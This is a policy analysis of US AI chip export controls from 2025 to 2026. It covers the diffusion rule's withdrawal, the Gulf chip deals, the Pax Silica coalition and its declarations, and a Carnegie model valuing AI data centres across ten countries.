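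Writing for CSIS in February, Harithas (2025) thought well-funded countries in the middle group would resent being "deliberately kept a generation behind the frontier". He thought it was naive to expect them to accept permanent dependence. They might instead try to join the top group, move closer to China or form a bloc of their own.

The cap offended some countries more than it immediately constrained them. India's national AI programme planned to buy 10,000 chips, a fifth of the cap. But the Indian conglomerate Reliance was reportedly planning a three-gigawatt data centre, which would have needed about forty times the cap, measured in H100s. Egan thought the perceived loss of sovereignty might have done as much damage as any practical effect, even in countries with no plans on that scale.

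### The withdrawal and its loose ends

BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (13 May 2025) criticised the rule for burdening companies and "downgrading" dozens of countries to second-tier status. Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing American technology with "trusted foreign countries". The administration abandoned the country tiers, although the Carnegie Endowment had recommended keeping them.

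BIS promised a replacement but did not publish one that year. It told its officers not to enforce the old rule, which remained in the regulations, and warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

This left doubt about which restrictions still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS responded on 31 May 2026 with guidance that a licence requirement dating from November 2023 covered Chinese-owned companies wherever they were, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The bureau, which had stopped enforcing the diffusion rule a year earlier, regarded this as a clarification.

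### The Action Plan and the full package

On 23 July 2025, the White House set out its own approach in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan describes a race for "global dominance" that the United States "and its allies" must win, and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. This gives the government a reason to seek as many users as possible for American chips and models, including users in countries that the diffusion rule would have capped.

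President Trump signed three orders the same day, including one to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack", according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The order told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer complete packages, from chips and data centres to models, security and applications, and to support the chosen packages with diplomacy and public finance. The administration's Action Plan offered the full stack to every country willing to join what it called America's AI alliance. Members would be customers, and the export order did not give them a vote or require them to adopt common laws.

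Selling full packages was almost the reverse of Washington's approach to 5G, for which it had promoted open radio access networks. A full package is simpler to buy and may be more secure if one group is responsible for all of it, but it also makes individual American suppliers harder to replace.

Partner countries have had trouble getting their own companies into the programme. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026), foreign firms appeared ineligible to join the groups offering packages. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced an initiative to bring partner countries' companies into the American stack. The Commerce Department's guidance the following month did not mention the initiative.

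### What each deal committed the parties to

The agreement with the Emirates, reached in May 2025, had the most specific terms. Egan cited reports that the country could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until 2027, and perhaps until 2030. The Emirati company G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building data centres in the Emirates would get the rest. For every facility it built at home, G42 had to build an equivalent one in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the agreement had strong guarantees against diversion of the chips, but neither government had published the details when Egan wrote in July.

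If the chips were Blackwells, three years of deliveries would give G42 about twice the computing power that the diffusion rule would have let one company with "national" status own in the Emirates by 2027. The American companies' share is harder to compare, because the rule could also have let them exceed the country's cap, depending on how much computing power they had elsewhere.

With Saudi Arabia, Washington mainly announced agreements between companies. Oracle, Google, Salesforce and Uber committed to invest a combined $80 billion in the two countries, and HUMAIN, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, arranged to get chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD. These contracts may bind the companies but do not commit the Saudi government to a policy on AI. Huawei was still the kingdom's main supplier of 5G equipment, and Egan observed that Saudi Arabia, unlike the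 Emirates, had not even claimed to be cutting its technology ties with China.

The United States signed "Technology Prosperity Deals" with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea in October. All three are memoranda that set out areas for cooperation and create no legal obligations. They include joint work between CAISI and its counterparts, and the deals with Japan and South Korea also include plans to promote AI exports and protect sensitive technology together. In December, Washington put the British deal on hold over wider trade disagreements.

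The closest allies received statements of intent, while the Emirates received a large but unpublished allocation of chips. Britain, Japan and South Korea needed an allocation less, because even the diffusion rule would have let their companies buy chips freely. But the statements would not protect them if a later administration rationed chips again.

### Egan's middle course

Egan made the fullest think-tank case for a policy between rationing and open selling in a report for CNAS, which had published *Common Code* five years earlier. A former Australian official who had worked on 5G security, she wanted to keep training of the most capable models in the United States and its closest allies and to supply "subfrontier" computing to other partners. She thought the diffusion rule had the right goals but that Washington had imposed it on allies without enough consultation.

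She looked abroad partly for practical reasons. New data centres in Virginia waited four to seven years to connect to the electricity grid. Recent nuclear reactors had taken over ten years to build in the United States, compared with less than nine in the Emirates and less than seven in China. If the shortage continued, American companies would move their largest projects to countries with spare power, whether or not the government had planned for it.

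Egan recommended different terms for six countries:

- Australia and Britain would host or support frontier computing through AUKUS, their security partnership with the United States. Her precedent was Pine Gap, the secret facility that Americans and Australians run together in central Australia.
- The Emirates and Saudi Arabia would get large data centres with safeguards, for which the security conditions in the withdrawn diffusion rule could serve as a starting point.
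- India and Brazil, which might otherwise move closer to China, would get agreements suited to their own plans, such as work on medicines in India and farming in Brazil.

She also wanted much stronger enforcement. She cited an estimate that smugglers had moved about 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024, and one known shipment was worth almost twice BIS's $57 million annual enforcement budget. To reassure buyers, she recommended "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it, so that even the American company running the data centre cannot read it. This would ease a government's fear of spying but not of losing its supply of chips.

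Egan's division depends on keeping partners' computing below the frontier, which is difficult because training a model of a given ability takes less compute over time. By her own figures, the compute needed halves about every eight months, so after two years a data centre one-eighth the size of today's largest could train a model as good as today's best. Such a model might be dangerous even if newer ones were better.

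The Emirati campus is even harder to classify as subfrontier. Egan cites a forecast that training a leading model in 2030 will require five gigawatts, which is the campus's planned capacity. A site that large would be subfrontier only if its owners agreed to limit it to running models and smaller training projects, or if the United States built considerably larger sites.

### Trusted, American and no longer democratic

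In 2020, Rasser and colleagues made liberal democratic values a condition of joining their proposed alliance. By January 2025, the Biden White House wrote of "shared values" and "trust standards", and wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails". The diffusion rule still applied democratic values as a limit on use, barring companies with special status from letting customers use their chips for repression. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security referred to "trusted foreign countries", and in July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan put American dominance first.

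"Trusted" is more flexible than "democratic". It can refer to a company's security record, a government's relations with China or its willingness to invest in the United States, so a country can become trusted even if it does not hold elections. Egan wanted "trusted democratic technologies" to support the spread of AI, but she acknowledged that the Emirates did not share American democratic values and had not fully cut its ties with China.

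There is a serious case for prioritising sales over ranking allies. If most countries build their hospitals, schools and ministries around American models, American safety practices and technical standards may spread without a treaty. The diffusion rule had also favoured only eighteen democracies and left out many others, including Poland and India, so ending it removed a grievance for far more democracies than it had favoured. China could not yet supply enough advanced chips to replace America's, and Egan thought Washington should win customers before China could do so.

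Yet China's weakness also meant that Washington could have asked for more. Egan herself argued that the Gulf states were unlikely to reject security conditions, because they could not buy as many chips anywhere else. If she was right, the United States had unusual bargaining power in 2025 and could have demanded published safeguards, limits on surveillance or laws on dangerous models. That power will shrink once the data centres are running. Washington will keep some influence because the owners will want newer chips, but using it would hurt American exporters.

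The administration also began to relax its restrictions on chip sales to China. From 15 January 2026, BIS would consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to Chinese buyers case by case rather than refusing them by default, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sellers had to show that American customers had enough supply, submit the chips for outside testing and check who would use them. If BIS approves more of these sales, third countries will gain less by accepting American conditions.

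### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

A Chinese company can train a model without importing chips if it rents computing power over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. On 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought in a rule against this. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing controls through third countries, while promoting "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes".

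The rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other embargoed countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That is only about 760 H100s, drawing roughly one megawatt. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several connected sites. Operators that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence and may lose access to future exports if they don't.

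The rule followed pressure from Congress and a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. BIS issued the rule but stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this before. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the House had already passed a bill to cover remote access. Senators were considering another bill that would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

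BIS finally repealed most of the diffusion rule in the same document, including the control on model weights. But it also went back to ranking countries, this time by the risk that chips would end up in China. It restored licence requirements for several groups of countries and extended them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which it said "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters can still buy chips for data centres in those five countries without this licence, while local competitors have to apply for one. Brazil was among the countries Egan had wanted to draw closer, and Singapore had already joined Pax Silica, the State Department's supply-chain coalition.

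## Pax Silica: a supply-chain coalition without a democracy test, December 2025 to November 2026

On 12 December 2025, seven months after dropping the diffusion rule, the United States signed a declaration on AI supply chains with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The group they founded, Pax Silica, has since become the largest that allied governments have created around AI. Its name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound refined into silicon for computer chips (The Korea Times, 2025). Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed the initiative and chairs its summits.

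The Pax Silica Declaration does not mention democracy or human rights. The State Department started with the inputs for AI, from minerals to data centres, and looked for governments that could help supply them, whereas advocates of the 5G-era coalitions had listed democracies first and then worked out what they might do together.

### What the signatories agreed to

The Declaration is about 500 words long. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text with its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

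It opens with points few governments would dispute. The signatories say they are committed to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. They recognise that reliable supply chains are indispensable, that AI is a "transformative force" and that their security depends on trustworthy systems. They expect AI to create demand for energy, minerals, manufacturing, hardware and "new markets not yet invented".

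They then encourage partnerships in eight areas: applications, frontier models, communications networks, chips and compute, advanced manufacturing, transport, minerals processing and energy. Together these cover the whole AI stack and the ships and ports that connect its layers. Companies would do most of the work. The signatories want to mobilise private money and promote a "shared and trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors".

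The signatories come closest to a promise when they say they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners the full stack of AI technology. They do not define a trusted partner or set a date.

Several clauses plainly concern China, though none names it. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to protect private investment from overcapacity and dumping (exports sold at unfairly low prices). They see a need to cooperate to enforce their own rules against "undue access, influence, or control" over sensitive technologies. They also intend to take complementary action against non-market policies "as appropriate", and to build trusted information networks, including fibre-optic cables and data centres.

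None of this is binding. The signatories "affirm", "believe", "seek" and "intend", and they set up no secretariat, budget, voting system or procedure for expelling a member. A government could sign and keep buying Chinese telecoms equipment without breaking any clause. It also would not have to regulate dangerous models, which O'Keefe and Belfield had wanted, or keep its chips from a repressive police force, which the diffusion rule had required of some companies.

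### A harder version of the text

The Lithuanian government's copy of the Declaration has the same wording as the Japanese one. NE Global's report on the first summit, *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, presented a different version as the complete text.

| Subject | Japanese and Lithuanian copies | NE Global's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | No mention of any leader | A paragraph recalling President Trump's call for new economic alliances |
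| Dependence | "Excessive dependencies" | "Coercive dependencies" |
| Overcapacity | No cause given | "State-backed" |
| Control over sensitive technology | No culprit given | "Countries or entities of concern" |
| Non-market policies | No country given | Those "of third countries" |
| Information networks | "Trusted" ones | "Only trusted" ones, free from control by countries or entities of concern |

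The last difference would have mattered most in practice. A government that intended to build only networks free from "entities of concern" would have struggled to justify keeping Huawei in its 5G system. Under the milder wording, each government decides which suppliers it trusts.

NE Global may have printed an earlier draft. The network clause in its version refers to "countries with countries or entities of concern", an error that officials would probably have caught before a signing ceremony. If it was a draft, either the partners or American officials anticipating their objections removed the reference to Trump and softened the language about China. The Lithuanian copy suggests that later entrants are offered the milder text. In September 2026, Lithuania was still planning to join, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

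### How many members

Governments signed the Declaration in the following order.

| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| 20 February | India | 10 |
| 17 March to 6 May | Sweden, Finland, Philippines, Norway | 14 |
| 23 June | European Union, Germany, Greece | 17 |
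| 26 June | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal | 25 |
| 31 July | Italy | 26 |

These totals count the European Union as one signatory and leave out the Netherlands. Asia Times reported that the Dutch attended the first summit without signing. Five days later they became a "non-signing partner", and in June Reuters reported that they would join despite a dispute with Washington over ASML. Lists from November 2026 include the Netherlands, which brings the total to 27.

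Published counts vary because of such cases. The Atlantic Council credited the launch with eleven signatories, apparently including governments that only attended or joined later. On 25 June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) put membership at 24 countries, which matches the table without the European Union. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new parties that day, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that the official list, published a day later, had ten new countries for the week. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August, which matches the table if the count stopped before Italy joined or left out the European Union.

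### Members chosen for what they supply

Most of the members have an obvious place in the supply chain. Japan makes chipmaking equipment and South Korea makes memory chips. Australia, Chile and Argentina mine metals that electronics and batteries need. The Philippines has nickel, copper and cobalt, as well as factories that package finished chips, and Panama has the canal. Nokia is based in Finland and Ericsson in Sweden.

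In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an essay for the think tank ORF America, Bean calls this a hub-and-spoke model. Washington adds an agreement with each partner to the common declaration and tries to use what that partner does best. By this logic, the Emirates and Qatar fit well because they have cheap energy and large state investment funds, and data centres need a lot of energy and capital. Kazakhstan is the world's largest uranium producer and has many of the minerals for which buyers now depend on China.

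All three are authoritarian states, which *Common Code* would have excluded. Without a test of shared values, Washington needs some other assurance that members will not pass technology on, particularly from the Emirates, which is importing advanced chips in far larger numbers than most members.

In February 2026, the Emirati company G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where American chips in its data centres were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised (Middle East AI News, *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, 2026). It would rely on cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits, and G42 presented it as a blueprint for other members. The Emirates also proposed such a platform for the whole coalition.

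This is close to the registry that Belfield wanted in 2024, except that the buyer would build it. Tracking by the buyer is better than none, and continuous records are harder to falsify than a yearly report. But G42 would be reporting on itself unless American officials or an independent inspector could check the hardware. The system would also not address surveillance by authorised users, only diversion.

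Choosing members by what they supply does not explain who is missing. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but took part as a guest and remains an observer, probably because most members do not recognise it as a state. Bean nevertheless counts it as part of the grouping. Canada has minerals, hydroelectric power and an AI industry, but is also only an observer. Bean records criticism of the absence of Canada and Mexico, the two countries whose supply chains are most closely tied to America's. France, which appeared on all three of the main 5G-era lists, takes part only through the European Union, while El Salvador and Paraguay are full signatories.

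### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, a larger group signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, put the number at 35 countries and regions. Signing did not make a government a member of Pax Silica; Bahrain, for example, signed but had not joined the coalition.

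The signatories committed to regulation that favours innovation, joint research on energy and critical minerals, and cooperation on chip supply. They also agreed to widen access to compute and make it easier for venture capital to cross borders. Exporting AI stacks together might help foreign firms that had struggled to join the American AI exports programme, but the governments agreed only to explore it.

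Helberg summed up the idea behind the statement by telling the summit that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". The Bletchley Declaration had focused on the risks of frontier AI, whereas the new statement's main message about regulation was that there should be less of it. Several governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Japan, had signed both. The two positions are compatible if governments avoid only rules that do little for safety, but the Opportunity Statement does not help a government defend strict rules for frontier models against objections from its industry.

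Helberg did discuss danger at the summit. He said he saw it "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security", and that the United States was managing the release of its most advanced models carefully so that partners would not come under attack. That month the Commerce Department had made Anthropic cut off foreign users of its newest models, so partners whom the Declaration had offered the "full stack" lost access to part of it. Asked about this, a State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive", but for a partner outside the United States the two could conflict.

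### China's organisation and the August letter

China has been building its own group. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered there. He presented it as a way to share AI with all countries, particularly developing ones, and to keep the technology from being limited to a few countries and companies.

A country may see no contradiction in belonging to both organisations, because they offer different things. Pax Silica offers investment, customers for minerals and some hope of getting American chips. China's organisation offers a say in setting rules and help from China, which releases many of its best models for download. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan belong to both.

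Washington was less relaxed about such overlaps. In mid-August 2026, Reuters reported that the United States planned to tell its partners in a letter that they had to pick sides in the AI race with China. The letter was still a draft at the time, and it remains unconfirmed whether Washington sent it.

The draft letter fits poorly with what the partners had signed. They had agreed to reduce excessive dependencies, which leaves room for some dependence on China, and they had not promised to stay out of any other organisation. Singapore and Kazakhstan would have the most to lose from an ultimatum. The United States would also lose something if they refused, and it could not easily expel them for their politics, because it chose members for specific resources that are hard to replace.

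### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the first ten governments to join Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. The ten were the seven founders, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. The State Department, quoted in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), said the new declaration turned shared principles into "a working partnership with a common baseline".

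The baseline is a common understanding that sensitive technology and critical infrastructure need protection. Sensitive technology includes software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capacity as well as finished goods. A technology qualifies if its theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a large military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure ranges from ports and power grids to the digital platforms that coordinate shipments. The signatories worried about disruption and hostile control of these systems, and about who might see the data flowing through them.

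The definitions are broad enough to cover much of a modern economy. They could still be useful, because governments that already agree on categories might negotiate deals like the 2023 one on chipmaking machines faster. But the signatories would enforce only their own national policies, which differ considerably.

They proposed five working groups, on:

- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in important industries
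- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs
- security and resilience

The State Department's account of the declaration referred to "Super Intelligence" supply chains and an emerging "Super Intelligence" era. Aschenbrenner had wanted time to pause if a superintelligent system looked unsafe, but none of the five groups' titles mentions testing or controlling such systems.

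Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign later that week, according to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), a brief on a Chinese financial news site. It is unclear whether they did. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still referred to the United States and nine other participants. The European signatures would matter a great deal for the working groups because ASML is based in the Netherlands.

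China responded within a day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, added that shutting China out would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' companies of a market.

The complaint about ideology fits the 5G-era plans better than Pax Silica, which includes Qatar, Kazakhstan and the Emirates and so does not require members to be democracies. The warning about costs deserves more attention, since American chip-equipment makers and ASML have earned a good part of their income in China. But Beijing has spent years trying to replace foreign chips with its own, so those companies could not count on keeping that market even without Pax Silica.

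Four days after the signing, Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The joint text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers reform of the United Nations, oil products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks, but not AI, chips or supply chains. The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day. The meeting therefore brought no visible change for Pax Silica, though partners that Washington had planned to ask to choose between the United States and China may have noticed how readily Trump met Xi.

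### Cargo checks in Panama

Pax Silica's defenders point to its projects. The one most closely tied to export controls is in Panama, where the State Department wants to build Pax Pass, a system for companies that ship AI hardware. Approved shippers would get faster customs processing. In exchange, the system would verify their cargo cryptographically and use AI to compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, so inspectors could focus on suspicious loads.

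Bean thought that tracking cargo in real time could help enforce export controls on chips and minerals. Catching false declarations at the port would be a real improvement on reconstructing smuggling routes afterwards. But the system would not stop chips smuggled by other routes, and most of the known cases passed through South-East Asia. The State Department hopes to extend the network later, as a "Silicon Highway", to countries including India and Indonesia, although Indonesia has not joined Pax Silica.

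The system would also give whoever runs it an unusually detailed view of members' trade. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) raised questions about who could see the data, how a company could correct an error and what would happen to firms that failed to gain trusted status. National authorities would still make customs decisions, but a shipper that the software marked as risky would face delays that its competitors avoided.

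The State Department announced the funding competition on 12 August 2026 and closed it eight days later. The department proposed to spend up to $50 million, but the public listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as zero. By 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to verify that anyone had received the money or started work. Bean's essay puts the request at $50 billion, a thousand times the amount the department announced.

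### The Philippine zone

The largest project is a 4,000-acre industrial zone in New Clark City, on the Philippine island of Luzon. The two governments announced it in April 2026, when the Philippines joined. It is meant to attract foreign companies to package chips, refine minerals and manufacture electronics. In August, the Philippine trade department stressed that the focus was manufacturing, not data centres.

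The case for the zone resembles the one Rasser and colleagues made for diversification in 2020. Too much minerals processing and basic chip production takes place in China, and a new site in a friendly country with lower wages would give buyers an alternative. The Philippines already assembles electronics and could move into better-paid work. Bean saw a "clear platform" for addressing weak points in the supply chain, but wrote that the partnerships with companies still had to be finalised.

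The dispute over who would govern the zone did more harm. In May, the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the land said the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. The Philippine government refused. Helberg denied that the United States had sought immunity. He said his remarks had been taken out of context and that he wanted legal certainty for investors. Whichever account is right, Philippine officials believed the United States had asked them to give up jurisdiction over part of their country.

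Farmers' groups oppose the conversion of agricultural land and fear that the zone will displace people. A coalition of scientists and technologists argues that the Philippines will supply raw materials while the valuable work stays abroad. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people were protesting in the Philippines as ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration. The protests make the project riskier for investors who have not yet committed.

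### Money, bargaining power and downloads

The public money is small for a coalition that aims to cover the whole AI stack. In March 2026, the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure. That is at most a fortieth of the cost Rasser and colleagues had estimated for a single chip factory. Bureaucracy Times pointed out that an announced intention is not an appropriation, and could not establish how much Congress had provided or the department had spent.

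Helberg answers that private and state investors will supply most of the capital. Bean names SoftBank, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala as proposed participants. Together they could finance several large projects. But they will want a return, so they are more likely to back data centres with paying customers than a refinery meant mainly to give buyers an alternative when China cuts off supplies. Public money would be most useful for projects like the refinery.

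Critics also object that the Declaration is not binding, but this matters less than its lack of specific commitments. The unpublished 2023 deal on chipmaking machines still led to national rules, because Washington had asked for specific restrictions. The Pax Silica Declaration sets out nothing as specific for its 27 signatories. If the working groups produce lists of equipment to control, or shared rules for screening investors, the Declaration's non-binding status will hardly matter.

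The hub-and-spoke design is harder to defend from a partner's point of view. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, a Spanish analysis, argues that the United States sees a fragmented Europe as easier to manage, and that the lack of a common European chip policy weakens the continent's bargaining position. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) is more optimistic, saying that signing on behalf of the whole European Union will improve coordination and create opportunities for European business. The Union's signature could strengthen Europe's bargaining position, but Sweden, Finland, Germany, Greece, Portugal and Italy also signed separately, and Washington can still deal with each of them alone.

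Bean said the coalition would gain credibility if, by its first anniversary in December 2026, it could show concrete investments, contracts to buy minerals, construction under way or money in the American budget. He warned that its approach would fail without clear benefits for partners, because countries might otherwise turn to less secure AI.

Chinese open-weight models make that warning more pressing. Customs checks and investment screening would not stop a hospital in Manila or a start-up in Lisbon from downloading one. The members agreed to support trusted developers but did not commit to avoiding Chinese ones, and a ban on Chinese models would be unpopular with businesses that had built products on a free one.

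Pax Silica would keep some influence even if those models became common in its member countries, because running them on a large scale would still require chips, most of which come from companies in or close to the coalition. The coalition would then sell the hardware while China supplied much of the software. To prevent that, the United States would have to offer its partners models that were good and cheap enough, and that they could count on remaining available. The Declaration does not guarantee that availability, since it promises only to "endeavor."

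## The case for building AI data centres across the democracies, June 2026

Pax Silica did not require its members to be democracies. In June 2026, two Washington think tanks argued that the United States should still build AI mainly with democracies. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimated what the same data centre would be worth to its owner in each of ten countries, and called for a coalition of democracies to build such sites. A week earlier, the Atlantic Council's AI commission had published a chapter on allies, including how far they could rely on American technology.

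The Carnegie paper expressed concern that America's allies were falling far behind. In 2025 the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing power and the European Union less than 5 per cent. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025, the same month that the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its planned AI "gigafactories". By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips and the Commission had not yet issued its formal call for proposals.

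### One data centre, ten countries

The Carnegie model describes a new 100-megawatt data centre full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, owned by a large cloud company that pays for it out of profits. The site is big, but a tenth the size of the largest AI data centre operating in early 2026. The model places the same site in each of ten countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Finland, India, South Korea, Australia and the United Arab Emirates.

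Life-cycle value is what the owner's future cash flows are worth today. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Estimate revenue, assuming that a chip initially rents for $10 an hour and is in use 70 per cent of the time.
2. Subtract the cost of construction, chips, electricity, staff and taxes over twelve years.
3. Add a value for the business at the end of that period, equal to eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.
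4. Discount all of these sums by about 6 per cent a year after inflation, because money that arrives later is worth less.

For a site in the United States, the result is roughly $10 billion.

### Time to power

"Time to power" is the wait between a project's approval and its first working chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that it affected returns more than any other cost or policy they tested.

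| Change at a US site | Value lost | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million | 5.4% |
| Electricity costs double | $441 million | 4.4% |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million | 3.4% |
| Electricity costs rise by 50% | $221 million | 2.2% |
| Three-month delay | $178 million | 1.8% |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% of it passed on to buyers | $172 million | 1.7% |

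Chips and other IT equipment make up 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of building an AI data centre, and they cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour lowers only the remainder. Electricity costs less than 5 per cent of revenue in the basic American case. A delay postpones all revenue, which is nearly $200 million a month once the site is at full capacity. It may also leave capital idle, and an AI developer that gets its chips late will train its next model late.

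The figure for a one-year delay is close to what discounting alone would produce. If every payment and receipt moves back a year at a 6 per cent rate, the total falls by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7 per cent, which is about $570 million on $10 billion. The result therefore depends heavily on the owner's cost of capital, and a company that borrows at higher rates would lose a larger share. The estimate also leaves out the cost of training the next AI model late, because it values computing at its rental price.

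Time matters less where electricity is expensive. British industrial power costs about three times as much as American power, according to the report. If doubling the power price costs a US site $441 million, tripling it would cost about $880 million. Britain's wait for power is ten months longer than America's, which would cost less than $543 million. On these rough figures, a British minister has at least as much reason to worry about the price of power as about the wait for it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think electricity subsidies are probably wasted, since any data centre that gets connected will be profitable anyway. But a company choosing between two profitable sites will prefer the cheaper one.

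The model also assumes that a data centre earns the same revenue in every country. When the authors checked this against cloud companies' prices for an older generation of chips, prices in most countries were within 10 per cent of one another, and South Korea's were 23 per cent higher. But they found that 5 per cent more revenue raises life-cycle value by about 8.5 per cent, so seemingly small price differences could reorder much of the ranking.

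### How the ranking moves

The Emirates rank first, about 3.5 per cent ahead of the United States. Finland, Canada and India take the next three places after the United States, and Germany comes last. The order largely follows time to power, which is 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

| Scenario | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
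| American projects speed up by nine months | The United States moves from second to first |
| American projects slow down by a year | The United States falls to fifth |
| Indian projects speed up by a year | India moves from fifth to second |
| Short Gulf war: six-month delay, 10% rise in non-IT construction costs, annual war insurance at 0.5% of capital cost | The Emirates fall 1.7% below the United States |
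| Long Gulf war: one-year delay, 20% rise in non-IT construction costs, annual war insurance at 1% of capital cost | The Emirates fall to sixth, 7.8% below the United States |

The war scenarios may be too mild. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that insuring $100 million of property in the Gulf cost $5 million after fighting broke out in 2026. That 5 per cent rate is five times the rate in their worse scenario. Owners might insure only part of a site, and prices may fall again, but an owner who paid that rate on the whole site would do much worse than sixth place suggests.

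The timelines are also uncertain. The authors have moderate to high confidence in their American figure, which draws on about twenty projects, and less confidence in the others. Their estimate for India's grid relies mainly on two projects by one company. The Emirati figure depends largely on a forecast for Stargate UAE. The first buildings there were complete, though untested, after nineteen months, so 22 months still looks achievable.

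### Faster connections at home

Most of the delay comes from the electricity grid. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and new data centres can wait up to seven years for a connection in Germany or northern Virginia. The Emirates move faster partly because officials can order state-owned utilities to prioritise AI. American developers often avoid the queue by burning gas on site until the grid connection arrives. In the model, a project that does this takes 18 months in the United States, compared with 30 for one that waits for the grid. On-site power costs more and pollutes, and one of the largest turbine makers has sold out through 2028.

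Phillips-Robins and colleagues want governments to shorten the wait in ways that cost taxpayers little:

- Charge developers fees as their applications advance, to clear speculative requests out of the queue. Industry insiders report that two-thirds of requests disappear when developers have to pay.
- Give priority to data centres that use clean energy, pay for grid upgrades or agree to cut their demand when the grid is under strain.
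- Connect new power plants before all the grid upgrades are complete, and limit their output at peak times. Texas does this and connects projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country.

The second proposal could free a great deal of capacity. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union would have room for about 110 gigawatts of data centres if those sites reduced their demand 1 per cent of the time.

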